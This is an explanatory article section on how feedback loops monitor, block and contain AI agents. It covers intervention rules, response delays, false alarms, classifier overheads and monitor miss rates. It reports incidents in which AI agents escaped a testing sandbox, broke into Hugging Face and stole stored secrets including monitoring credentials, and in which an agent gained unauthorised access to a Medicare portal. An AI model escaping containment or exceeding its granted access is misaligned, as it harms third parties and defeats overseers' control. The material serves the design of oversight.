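Many tasks have no fallback this simple. If the loop halts an agent that is negotiating a contract by email, the company's silence may lose the contract. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) considers it an open question how to adapt Simplex to language-model agents, which fail by reasoning badly and disregarding protocols. Switching back to the agent is also harder. A machine is ready once it has returned to a safe state, but an agent may still have the planted instruction in the text it works from, so it should restart from a clean copy.

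### AgentSpec and MI9

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules that connect events to interventions. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The proposed transfer is the trigger, the check tests whether the recipient is outside the family, and the enforcement is a request for the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or tell the model which rule it is about to break and have it plan again. The checks return only true or false, so there is no score to calibrate.

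The researchers tested AgentSpec on code-writing agents, simulated household robots and self-driving cars. The code agent received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and tried to run a program in 422 cases. Of these programs, 58, all from two categories, did not contain the fault the instruction had asked for. AgentSpec flagged 333 of the other 364, or 91%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 that they judged harmless run.

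With the household robots, AgentSpec prevented every hazardous task in ten categories. Without it, the robots completed between 15% and 79% of the hazardous tasks in nine of the ten. Completion of safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26% with AgentSpec. The cars obeyed the traffic rules in all eight scenarios. Experts had written the rules for these kinds of hazard, so the results show that the rules worked on known dangers but are weaker evidence about unforeseen ones.

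Rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, did less well. They caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. One rule banned household robots from pouring at all, which would have stopped them from watering plants. Another made a car brake suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, while the experts' rule adjusted the car's following distance. Both of o1's rules addressed a real danger with a poor intervention.

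Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, focus more on degrees of intervention. Most of them worked in model risk management at Barclays, and they warn that abruptly stopping a trading agent could leave its positions unhedged, meaning exposed to price changes. MI9 therefore has four levels of containment:

1. The agent continues under closer monitoring, and people check its high-risk decisions.
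2. It finishes its current task but can't make new plans until somebody has reviewed it.
3. It loses some of its tools or gets read-only versions of them.
4. It works in isolation, where its tools return realistic but simulated responses.

MI9 stops the agent completely only if these levels fail. In a sample plan for an investment bank, MI9 monitors a trading agent more closely if the agent strays more than two standard deviations from its strategy. It removes tools if the agent accesses an unauthorised financial instrument, and isolates the agent if its position exceeds 150% of its limit.

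Some of MI9's rules cover sequences of events. A proposed bank transfer, for example, starts a 60-second wait for a manager's approval. If none arrives, MI9 treats this as a violation and chooses a level of containment. Its designers say that events arriving out of order may cause missed violations but never false interventions. That claim seems too strong for this rule, because if the record of an approval arrived late, the approval would appear to be missing.

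They also say that halting legitimate work by mistake is often worse than occasionally missing a violation. In the threshold formula, this would mean intervening only when the risk is above 50%. That threshold may suit a trading desk that can close a bad position within minutes, but it would be far too high for an agent that handles medical records.

The tests used 1,033 synthetic scenarios. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations but blocked only 57.8% of the attempts. The better of two combinations of existing monitoring tools detected 93.98% and blocked 11.6%. One language model wrote the scenarios and later scored the results, and another produced the logs of how each system responded. The interventions were therefore simulated, and the figures don't show that MI9 can stop real agents or that the agents' work would be in a safe state afterwards.

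### Authority to intervene

Somebody has to decide whose costs go into the threshold formula. Suppose a leaked customer record costs the company €9 and the customer €90, while a false intervention costs €1. The threshold is 10% if the company counts only its own losses, and 1% if it also counts the customer's. A manager whose budget pays for false interventions but not for leaks should therefore not set the threshold alone.

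Kaptein and colleagues let the organisation set the thresholds. They note that a change to a policy affects every agent at once, so the organisation should number each version and log which one applied to each decision. MI9 uses authority matrices, which specify who may pass which permissions to whom, and these permissions expire. A similar matrix could specify who may change a threshold.

Telukunta and colleagues would automate some of these changes. They borrow the error budget from engineers who keep large websites running, and widen or narrow an agent's autonomy according to how much of its budget is left. If a support agent is allowed 100 wrong decisions a month and has made 80 by the tenth, it might no longer be allowed to issue refunds on its own. Widening autonomy automatically is riskier than narrowing it, because unreported errors don't count against the budget. It would be safer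 to let software tighten the limits but require a person to loosen them. For the same reason, any staff member on duty should be able to stop an agent, but fewer people should be able to restart it.

The people affected by an intervention usually have no part in it. In the AgentSpec example, the user who asked for the transfer also decides whether it goes ahead, and Bob has no say. A customer whose refund the loop has blocked needs to know what happened and why, and to reach somebody who can reverse it. The deterministic rules that Kaptein and colleagues require help here, because the company can rerun the decision and tell her which rule and facts led to it.

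Rerunning a decision can't show whether the facts behind it were right. If the company's records contain the wrong delivery date, the engine will refuse a customer's refund every time. The person who hears her appeal therefore needs the authority to correct the record and issue the refund. If the appeal succeeds, the company should count the refusal as a false intervention when it next reviews the threshold.

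## How fast the loop must be

A loop can choose the right intervention and still carry it out too late. Suppose an agent orders a €1,200 payment at 16:20, and the company's bank sends payments at 17:00. The company can cancel the order until then, so the loop has 40 minutes to act. The time the loop needs has up to six parts.

| Part | What takes time | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Recording the step and passing the record to the checker | 1 minute |
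| Evaluation | Computing the violation score | 2 seconds |
| Decision | Comparing the score with the thresholds | Well under a second |
| Human review | Reaching an accountant and waiting for her judgement | 25 minutes |
| Intervention | Getting the cancellation to the bank | 5 minutes |
| Rule revision | Changing the rule or threshold afterwards | 3 weeks |

The first five parts add up to about 31 minutes, so the cancellation arrives in time. If the accountant is in a meeting and opens the request 15 minutes later, the total is 46 minutes and the money has gone. The condition for prevention is

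t_sensing + t_evaluation + t_decision + t_review + t_intervention < T

where T is the time from the start of the violation to irreversible harm. A part that doesn't apply counts as zero. If the sum is longer than T, the loop only detects the violation, though it may still limit the damage.

Revising a rule takes too long to affect the payment that prompted it, but the revision has to be finished before the next similar case arrives. If a fraudulent invoice arrives every ten days and the revision takes three weeks, two more will be handled under the old rule.

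Harm often builds up gradually, so a loop that is too slow to prevent all of it can still prevent some. An agent sending 5,000 customer records to an outside address at 50 records a second takes 100 seconds to finish. A loop that takes 18 seconds in total stops the agent after it has sent 900 records and protects the remaining 4,100.

The company can avoid this race by making the agent wait for the check to finish before acting. The action then can't do any harm while the check runs, however long that takes, but the user has to wait too.

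### The cost of checking every step

If an agent makes 200 tool calls and waits half a second for a check on each, the task takes 100 seconds longer. Checking only the riskiest 5% of calls adds 5 seconds, but the other 190 calls go ahead unchecked, and the company has to find any violations among them later. If the riskiest 5% contain 90% of the violations, the checks miss one violation in ten.

The loop saves this much time only if it can identify the risky calls almost instantly, for instance by the type of tool. A classifier that took 0.4 seconds to rank each call would use up 80 of the 95 seconds saved.

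When the agent can reverse a step, the check can run while the model works out the next one. If the model takes three seconds to do that, a half-second check adds no waiting. The loop only needs the check's result before the agent does something irreversible. This is one reason Raj separates fast and slow paths.

Human review takes far longer than a software check. If a person had to approve the 10 risky calls and spent two minutes on each, the task would take 20 minutes longer.

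### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed measurements of how much overhead continuous checking adds. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples based on a written set of rules, the "constitution". The classifiers are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

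The first version used one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the answer as the model wrote it. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic then reduced the computing power needed. Anthropic first replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers who tried to break this version found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but it needed 50% more computing power to run.

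The next version had two stages. A light classifier, which used about a third as much compute as the main one, read all the traffic and passed roughly 10% of it to the main classifier. Together they used 1/3 + 0.10, or about 43%, of the compute needed to run the main classifier on everything. The light classifier accounted for 77% of that, so any large further saving had to come from the first stage.

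The final version therefore uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe calculates a weighted sum of the model's activations, which the model computes anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In use, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combined the probe's score with that of a larger classifier.

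| System | Compute, with the older design as 100 | Refusals on production traffic | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe with second-stage classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The compute figures are relative to the older classifiers, not to the model. If the older classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the new system adds 0.035 × 23.7%, or about 0.8%. This is close to the 1% that Srikumar and Nguyen cite.

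Cunningham and colleagues contrast the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But their own version of the older design, with its threshold set to keep refusals low, refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture explains little of the fall. Its clearest achievement is that checking takes much less compute without the system being easier to break. The last vulnerability figure is imprecise because it rests on one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

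Waiting time depends on more than compute. The probe scores each token as the model writes it, so it causes almost no wait. But Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens in training, and apply a similar moving average in use, so that one odd token can't trigger a refusal. This makes false interventions rarer but may delay recognition by several tokens. At 50 tokens a second, 16 tokens take about a third of a second.

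A delay that short matters little for text, because the system can cut off a harmful answer before it contains much detail. A tool call can cause harm as soon as the software runs it, so a loop that governs an agent has to wait for the final score before allowing the call. Companies that rent a model usually can't use a probe, so the two-stage classifier's figure of 27.8 is a better guide to their overhead.

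### When late correction makes things worse

In the outer loop, delay can also make the corrections themselves harmful. Suppose a company wants its loop to send 2% of refunds to a manager, but the actual share has been 3% for some time. Every Monday the safety team reads the latest report and moves the threshold far enough to remove 80% of the excess it sees. If x is the deviation from the target in percentage points, then

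x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

where k is the strength of the correction, here 0.8, and d is the age of the data in weeks. The table shows the deviation after each week.

| Week | Current data (d = 0) | One week old (d = 1) | Two weeks old (d = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.76 | −1.40 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.28 | −1.56 |
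| 5 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −1.08 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 2.15 |

When the data is two weeks old, the team's first change removes most of the excess. But the next two reports still cover the weeks before that change, so the team loosens the threshold by the same amount twice more. By week 3 it has removed 2.4 points to correct an excess of 1 point, and only 0.6% of refunds reach a manager. When the reports show this, the team tightens the threshold, and again it continues for too long. In week 8 the share is 4.15%, further from the target than at the start.

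The deviation settles at zero only if

0 < k < 2cos(dπ/(2d+1))

The upper limit on strength is 2 for current data, 1 for data one week old and about 0.62 for data two weeks old. A strength of 0.8 therefore works in the first two cases and fails in the third. With data 13 weeks old, as in a quarterly report, the limit is about 0.12.

A team with old data can therefore make smaller corrections or change the threshold less often. If it waits three weeks after each change, the two-week-old report already reflects that change, and the deviation falls from 1 to 0.2 and then to 0.04. The team can also record recent changes and subtract their expected effect from the excess in the report.

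Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, reach a similar conclusion for control systems in which an AI agent can switch between strategies while the system runs. They add up the delays from computing, calling tools, switching and other steps into a total delay τ. If the system settles at rate γ without delay, it settles at only γ − βτ with it, where β measures how sensitive the system is to delay. For their proof of stability to hold, the average time between switches must be longer than

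ln ν / (γ − βτ)

where ν limits how far a single switch can set the system back. In their simulation without delay, the formula required at least 1.30 seconds between switches, and the system actually became unstable at about 1.2. If delay used up half of γ, the required time would double to 2.6 seconds.

They also suggest hysteresis, which means using a different limit for switching in each direction. The refund team might loosen its threshold only when the share exceeds 3% and tighten it only when the share drops below 1%. Small errors in the report would then cause no change.

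Eslami and Yu caution that the quantities in their conditions may be hard to estimate when a language model makes the decisions. The refund model is simpler and becomes unrealistic sooner. With data two weeks old, it gives an impossible share of −0.3% by week 12. In reality the swings would eventually stop growing, and the team would alternate between reviewing almost nothing and reviewing far too much. The model also assumes that the team knows exactly how far to move the threshold and that nothing else affects the share.

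More importantly, the model treats errors in the two directions as equivalent, although extra reviews in one week do not undo a bad refund from a week with too few. The model also does not apply to a single intervention in the inner loop, such as blocking one email, because no later correction depends on that intervention.

### Delays in three incidents

Three incidents in 2026 show how long real loops took. In each, part of the delay was technical (the time sensors and software needed) and the rest was institutional (the time people and organisations took to judge a signal, authorise a response or tell somebody else).

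In March, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anybody caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. They don't say how much of that time passed before the first alert, which is the only part a faster monitor would shorten.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is documented in much more detail. OpenAI says in its technical report that it was testing its models' hacking ability in a sandbox with some safeguards switched off. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July to look for solutions to the test.

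OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert two weeks earlier, on 27 June. Staff traced the suspicious activity to the hacking test, but those on call advised no need to stop the run. On 5 July a second alert led staff to discover that agents had taken over an internal server for software packages. They took the server offline that day, rebuilt it and fixed the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July.

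Just after midnight on 8 July, an agent reached the internet through the rebuilt server. Hugging Face's systems first disclosed internal data to the agents at 04:38 on 11 July, more than three days later. (All times for this attack are in UTC.)

The 27 June alert therefore came early enough, and the main failure was in the decision. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping that run alone might not have prevented the attack, because agents later escaped through a different flaw. OpenAI would probably have had to suspend the whole test until it had a safer sandbox.

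Another alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. To prevent that, the loop would have had to finish within 2 hours and 40 minutes of the alert. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

The intervention took days to complete, even after people had decided to act. OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test by 20 July, but it didn't stop all training and use of the main model involved until 25 July.

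Hugging Face had meanwhile dealt with the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026), published on 16 July before the company knew whose agents were responsible, reports that AI-assisted monitoring had detected the compromise. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face had already begun containment when the two companies made contact. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

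The attackers' log contained more than 17,000 events. Even spread over five days, that is more than two a minute, too many for a person to review as they happen. Hugging Face used a language model to analyse the log, and reports that this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands, so it switched to an open model on its own computers. A company can avoid that delay by choosing and testing such a model beforehand.

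OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitors find concerning activity. For serious alerts, the company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This change in how staff handle doubt matters at least as much as the time limits. The rule would have called for a pause after the alert of 27 June, because staff had confirmed that the suspicious activity was real.

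Responding within an hour would have been fast enough on 19 July to prevent the theft of the 956 secrets. On 11 July, agents shared Hugging Face's credentials with one another 26 minutes after the company's data leaked, so an hour would have been too slow if the leak had been the first warning. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

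#### The Medicare portal

Institutional delay was much longer in the third incident. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The access took place early on 19 June, Australian time.

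| Interval | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days | OpenAI found it only in a retrospective review of past runs |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 29 days | OpenAI was still investigating |
| From the email to its first reading | 35.5 hours | Staff checked the public inbox once a day |
| From the reading to taking the portal offline | About 4 days | A weekend, checks on the flaw, and consultation among executives |

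The delay in the first interval was partly institutional, although it looks technical because no alert reached anyone in time to stop the agent. Companies decide which systems to monitor, and OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that it had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work and paid less attention to research workloads.

The delay over the next 29 days was almost entirely institutional. OpenAI said it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short warning on 12 August would have been enough for the agency to start checking the portal.

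An earlier email could have shortened the time in which somebody else might have exploited the same flaw, but it could not have stopped the agent, which had finished long before. The portal stayed online for about 88 days after the agent's access, and the email arrived on day 83. (Press reports say day 84 because they count from the June date outside Australia, which was a day earlier.) A legal reporting deadline that started when OpenAI discovered the access could have shortened only the 29 days between that discovery and the email.

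Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, could in principle have detected the access without OpenAI's help, as Hugging Face did. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

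## False interventions

A feedback loop that has to act faster can check less before it acts, so it will stop more harmless work. OpenAI's new rule is to pause when in doubt, which allows a faster response but causes some needless stops.

A false intervention acts against behaviour that broke no rule. This is different from a correct intervention that does more harm than the violation. Suppose an agent that may work only until 17:00 is merging duplicate customer records, and at 17:01 the feedback loop stops it halfway through a merge. The detector worked, since the agent did break the rule, but a customer has lost half her order history because of a one-minute overrun. A more accurate detector would not have prevented this loss, so the loop should have let the agent finish that merge.

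*AgentGuard* (2026) found both kinds of harm when reviewers compared 300 runs of a coding agent with and without a set of learned guardrails. The guardrails prevented abnormal actions in 129 runs. They also caused the agent to leave harmless work undone in 55 runs, including 29 in which they prevented an abnormal action. In 7 runs, the agent did something abnormal that it had not done without the guardrails.

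People may also disagree about what the rule means. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent tried to delete them from the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. Blocking the deletion would be a false intervention only if she had authorised it.

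*Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) includes 91 steps in which the user had forbidden the agent to create files, but the agent's task instructions required it to create one. The benchmark tests only for actions caused by an attacker's planted text, so it counts these steps as acceptable and any block as an error. GPT-5.5, acting as the guard, blocked 86 of the steps and Claude Sonnet 5 blocked 31, each time citing the user's prohibition. Many users would call these blocks correct. A company whose instructions conflict in this way needs to state which one takes priority.

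### Rare violations

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if violations are rare. Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 break a rule. The detector catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

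Only 90 of about 5,090 alerts are right, or 1.8%. In general, the share of alerts that are right is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of actions that are violations, r is the share of violations caught, and f is the share of harmless actions flagged. Catching all 100 violations would raise the result only to 2.0%. For half the alerts to be right, the detector could flag no more than about one harmless action in 11,000.

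Benchmarks can hide this problem because they contain far more failures than real operation does. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the test runs had failed, and between 97% and 99% of the detectors' flags were correct. One of these detectors caught 63% of failures and flagged 10% of successful runs. If only 5% of runs failed, a quarter of its flags would be correct, and if 1% failed, only 6% would be.

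A low share can still be acceptable when a missed violation does much more harm than a needless stop. But in the example with a million actions, somebody has to read about 56 false alerts for each real one.

### Long tasks

Small error rates also add up over the steps of a task. If a check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, the chance that a harmless task of 200 steps is interrupted at least once is

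1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

To keep this chance below 5%, the check could wrongly block only about one step in 3,900.

Errors are rarely independent, because one unusual file or request can set off the same check several times. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe meant to detect the moment an agent gives in and leaks data. At a nominal 5% false-flag rate per tool call, independent errors would have affected about 69% of runs, but the actual figure was 59% because the flags clustered. Clustering leaves more runs uninterrupted but makes others harder to finish, so a company should measure interruptions per task as well as per step.

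### Repeated tests

The outer loop has a similar problem when it tests the whole system repeatedly. Suppose a safety team tests every Monday whether complaints have increased, using the usual 5% significance level. In any week when nothing has changed, the test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes all year and the tests are independent, the team should expect two or three false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%.

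The team could run each weekly test at about the 0.1% level, which would bring the yearly risk back to 5%. But it would then need stronger evidence to detect a real decline, and the 5% limit would cover only those 52 weeks.

Monitoring software often tests much more than once a week. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined a common method that repeats a test at the 5% significance level on recent data whenever a new observation arrives. The method raised a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

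Tests that are valid at all times avoid this by treating the evidence as a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with €1 and bets, at fair odds, that something has changed. As long as nothing has, no betting strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then limits the chance that her wealth M ever reaches c euros:

P(M ≥ c at any time) ≤ 1/c

If the alarm is set to go off at €20, the chance that it ever goes off while nothing has changed is at most 5%, however often the team checks.

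*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies this to monitoring deployed models. Each new observation gets a value p between 0 and 1, where a low value means the observation looks unusual compared with earlier data. If nothing has changed, every value is equally likely. One of the paper's bets multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 − p, so a p of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45 and a p of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Nine observations in a row with a p of 0.05 would take her from €1 to more than €20.

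WATCH is also designed to avoid alarms about real but harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a model to predict sepsis. If its patients become somewhat younger, the data change, but the model may work just as well. WATCH adjusts to the new mix of patients and raises an alarm only if the predictions still don't fit.

The guarantee delays detection somewhat. With the risk of ever raising a false alarm set at 1%, WATCH needed between 116 and 190 observations on average to detect a harmful change in three datasets. An earlier method with a comparable guarantee needed between 537 and 803. The researchers used public datasets, introduced the changes themselves, and monitored small neural networks, so the results don't show how WATCH would perform with live agents. WATCH also needs the true outcome of each case, which a support operation may learn only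 after an appeal.

*E-valuator* (2025) uses the same principle within a single agent run. After each step, it compares how likely the scores so far would be in a failed run and in a successful one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out that these likelihoods have to be estimated from past runs, which weakens the guarantee. The limit on false alarms also applies to each run separately, so a company with a 5% limit could still get 50 false alarms a day from 1,000 harmless runs.

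An alarm can also be false because the measuring instrument has changed. Many companies use a language model as a judge to score their system's answers, and the model's provider may update it without notice. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of answers that people have already scored and having the judge rescore them at regular intervals. If the judge's scores on this set change, the judge has changed. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs in which Li replaced one version of the judge with another.

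### Claude Code's auto mode

The best-documented error rates for a system in everyday use come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask the user for permission first. In auto mode, software decides whether to allow most of these actions.

Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check, since the user can review and reverse such edits. Nearly everything else goes to a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about only the actions the first has flagged, then decides. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions.

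| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column uses 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic does not explain how it knew these calls were harmless. If it assumed so, some of the blocks it counts as false may have been correct. The second column uses 52 actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The third column uses 1,000 attempts that Anthropic generated.

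In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Authorisation is therefore the hardest part of the judgement and the part on which people are most likely to disagree.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on such cases, using 128 prompts that made the user's aim clear but left open which files or servers the agent could touch, or how much risk was acceptable. Of the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it blocked 22 of the 69 harmless ones (31.9%) and missed 64 of the other 91 (70.3%). According to BestHub's summary, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Claude Opus labelled the actions and people verified the labels. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so they don't see a contradiction with Anthropic's figures.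 Some of the 22 false blocks may be disagreements about what the user had authorised.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but does not give a new rate of false blocks. It is therefore unclear whether the stronger classifier also interrupts users needlessly more often.

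Block rates from customers don't show whether the blocks were correct. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one block, so Gusto's figure could be the same even if every block was wrong.

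### Guardrail benchmarks

Most other published rates come from tests on recorded or simulated runs. *SafetyDrift* (2026) used a language model to judge whether runs were becoming unsafe. *AgentForesight* (2026) compared several models with one trained specifically to give early warnings. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) monitored an agent operating a desktop computer for signs such as repeated actions and phrases like "going in circles".

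| Source | Monitor | False alarms on good runs | Bad runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SafetyDrift* | Language model, no context | 38.2% | 52.6% |
| *SafetyDrift* | Language model, three steps of context | 47.1% | 57.9% |
| *AgentForesight* | GPT-4.1 | 85.8% | 38.0% at the right step |
| *AgentForesight* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.2% | 54.0% at the right step |
| *AgentForesight* | Specially trained small model | 2.4% | 59.5% at the right step |
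| Kumar and colleagues | Behavioural signals | 6.6% | 42.3% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the tests define a bad run differently. Kumar and colleagues count a run as bad if the benchmark's automatic scoring marked it as not fully solved, whether or not the agent broke a rule. In SafetyDrift's collection, 186 of 357 runs contain a violation, a far higher share than a company would tolerate in practice. The table still suggests that a general-purpose language model makes a poor alarm without special training, and more context did not help it much.

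A low false-alarm rate may also mean that a monitor hardly ever raises an alert. *PrefixGuard* (2026) set its monitors' thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 10%. At those thresholds, 25 of the 48 trained monitors raised no alert on any test run.

Scoring whole runs can also hide false interventions. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) marked the step at which each bad run went wrong. Language models generated the runs from real incident patterns, another model checked them, and four annotators with a security background reviewed them. A guard with 847 fixed patterns flagged 86% of the bad runs, but more than three quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. A benchmark that scores whole runs would count these early alerts as successes, although in operation they would have stopped harmless work. Felicia and colleagues acknowledge that their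 runs are cleaner than real logs.

*StepGuard* (2026) analysed 307 of its guard's false positives by hand to see what caused them. In 43.6% of them, the agent had used a sensitive tool for a harmless purpose. In another 25.7%, it had met something suspicious and handled it safely. So a guard may penalise an agent for reading a planted instruction even if the agent ignored it.

### Alert fatigue and automation bias

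People who see many false alerts tend to stop reading them carefully. Srikumar and Nguyen write that security analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. This figure does not measure how much of the burnout comes from false alerts, or how many real attacks staff miss as a result.

An experiment by Anthropic measured lapses of attention more directly. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and approve or refuse the agent's commands. At one point in each session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

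Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. The comparison also leaves out how often each side would have refused a harmless command. It is reasonably good evidence that frequent approval requests make people careless, but does not show that auto mode interrupts people at the right moments.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that rate alone proves little. It is more worrying that many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off the permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

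False interventions can last longer because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output with too little scrutiny. If the system is usually right, a manager who reviews blocked refunds may uphold a wrong block. A commentary on Mondaq, a website for legal articles, argues that this bias is a predictable response to reliable systems and that reminders to "review carefully" won't prevent it. It recommends random checks outside the normal queue, so that reviewers can't tell which cases will receive scrutiny. The commentary reports no measurements. A company could test its reviewers by adding a few blocks it knows to be wrong and counting how many they overturn.

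A more accurate detector may reduce alert fatigue while making automation bias worse. Improving the detector is therefore no substitute for checking the reviewers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two air accidents, the automatic intervention itself endangered the aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when this angle became too high. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

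On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down although the real angle was normal. The pilots brought it back up with the electric trim switches, but after a few seconds MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, MCAS again reacted to a false reading on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed and killed 157 people.

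Few flights had a false MCAS intervention, but a single error can be catastrophic, so a low rate is weak evidence of safety. MCAS could repeat a powerful intervention without limit, based on one sensor's reading that it did not check against the other sensor's. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

An override has to work in the conditions that the intervention has already created. Pilots could override MCAS by switching off the electric trim. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's flight before the crash met the same fault, did this and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched it off, but they were flying too fast to move the trim by hand. After they switched it back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

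In the redesigned version, MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the control column. As a result, an aircraft with one faulty sensor flies without MCAS, even if the angle really does become too high. Regulators accepted this missed intervention to remove the more dangerous false one.

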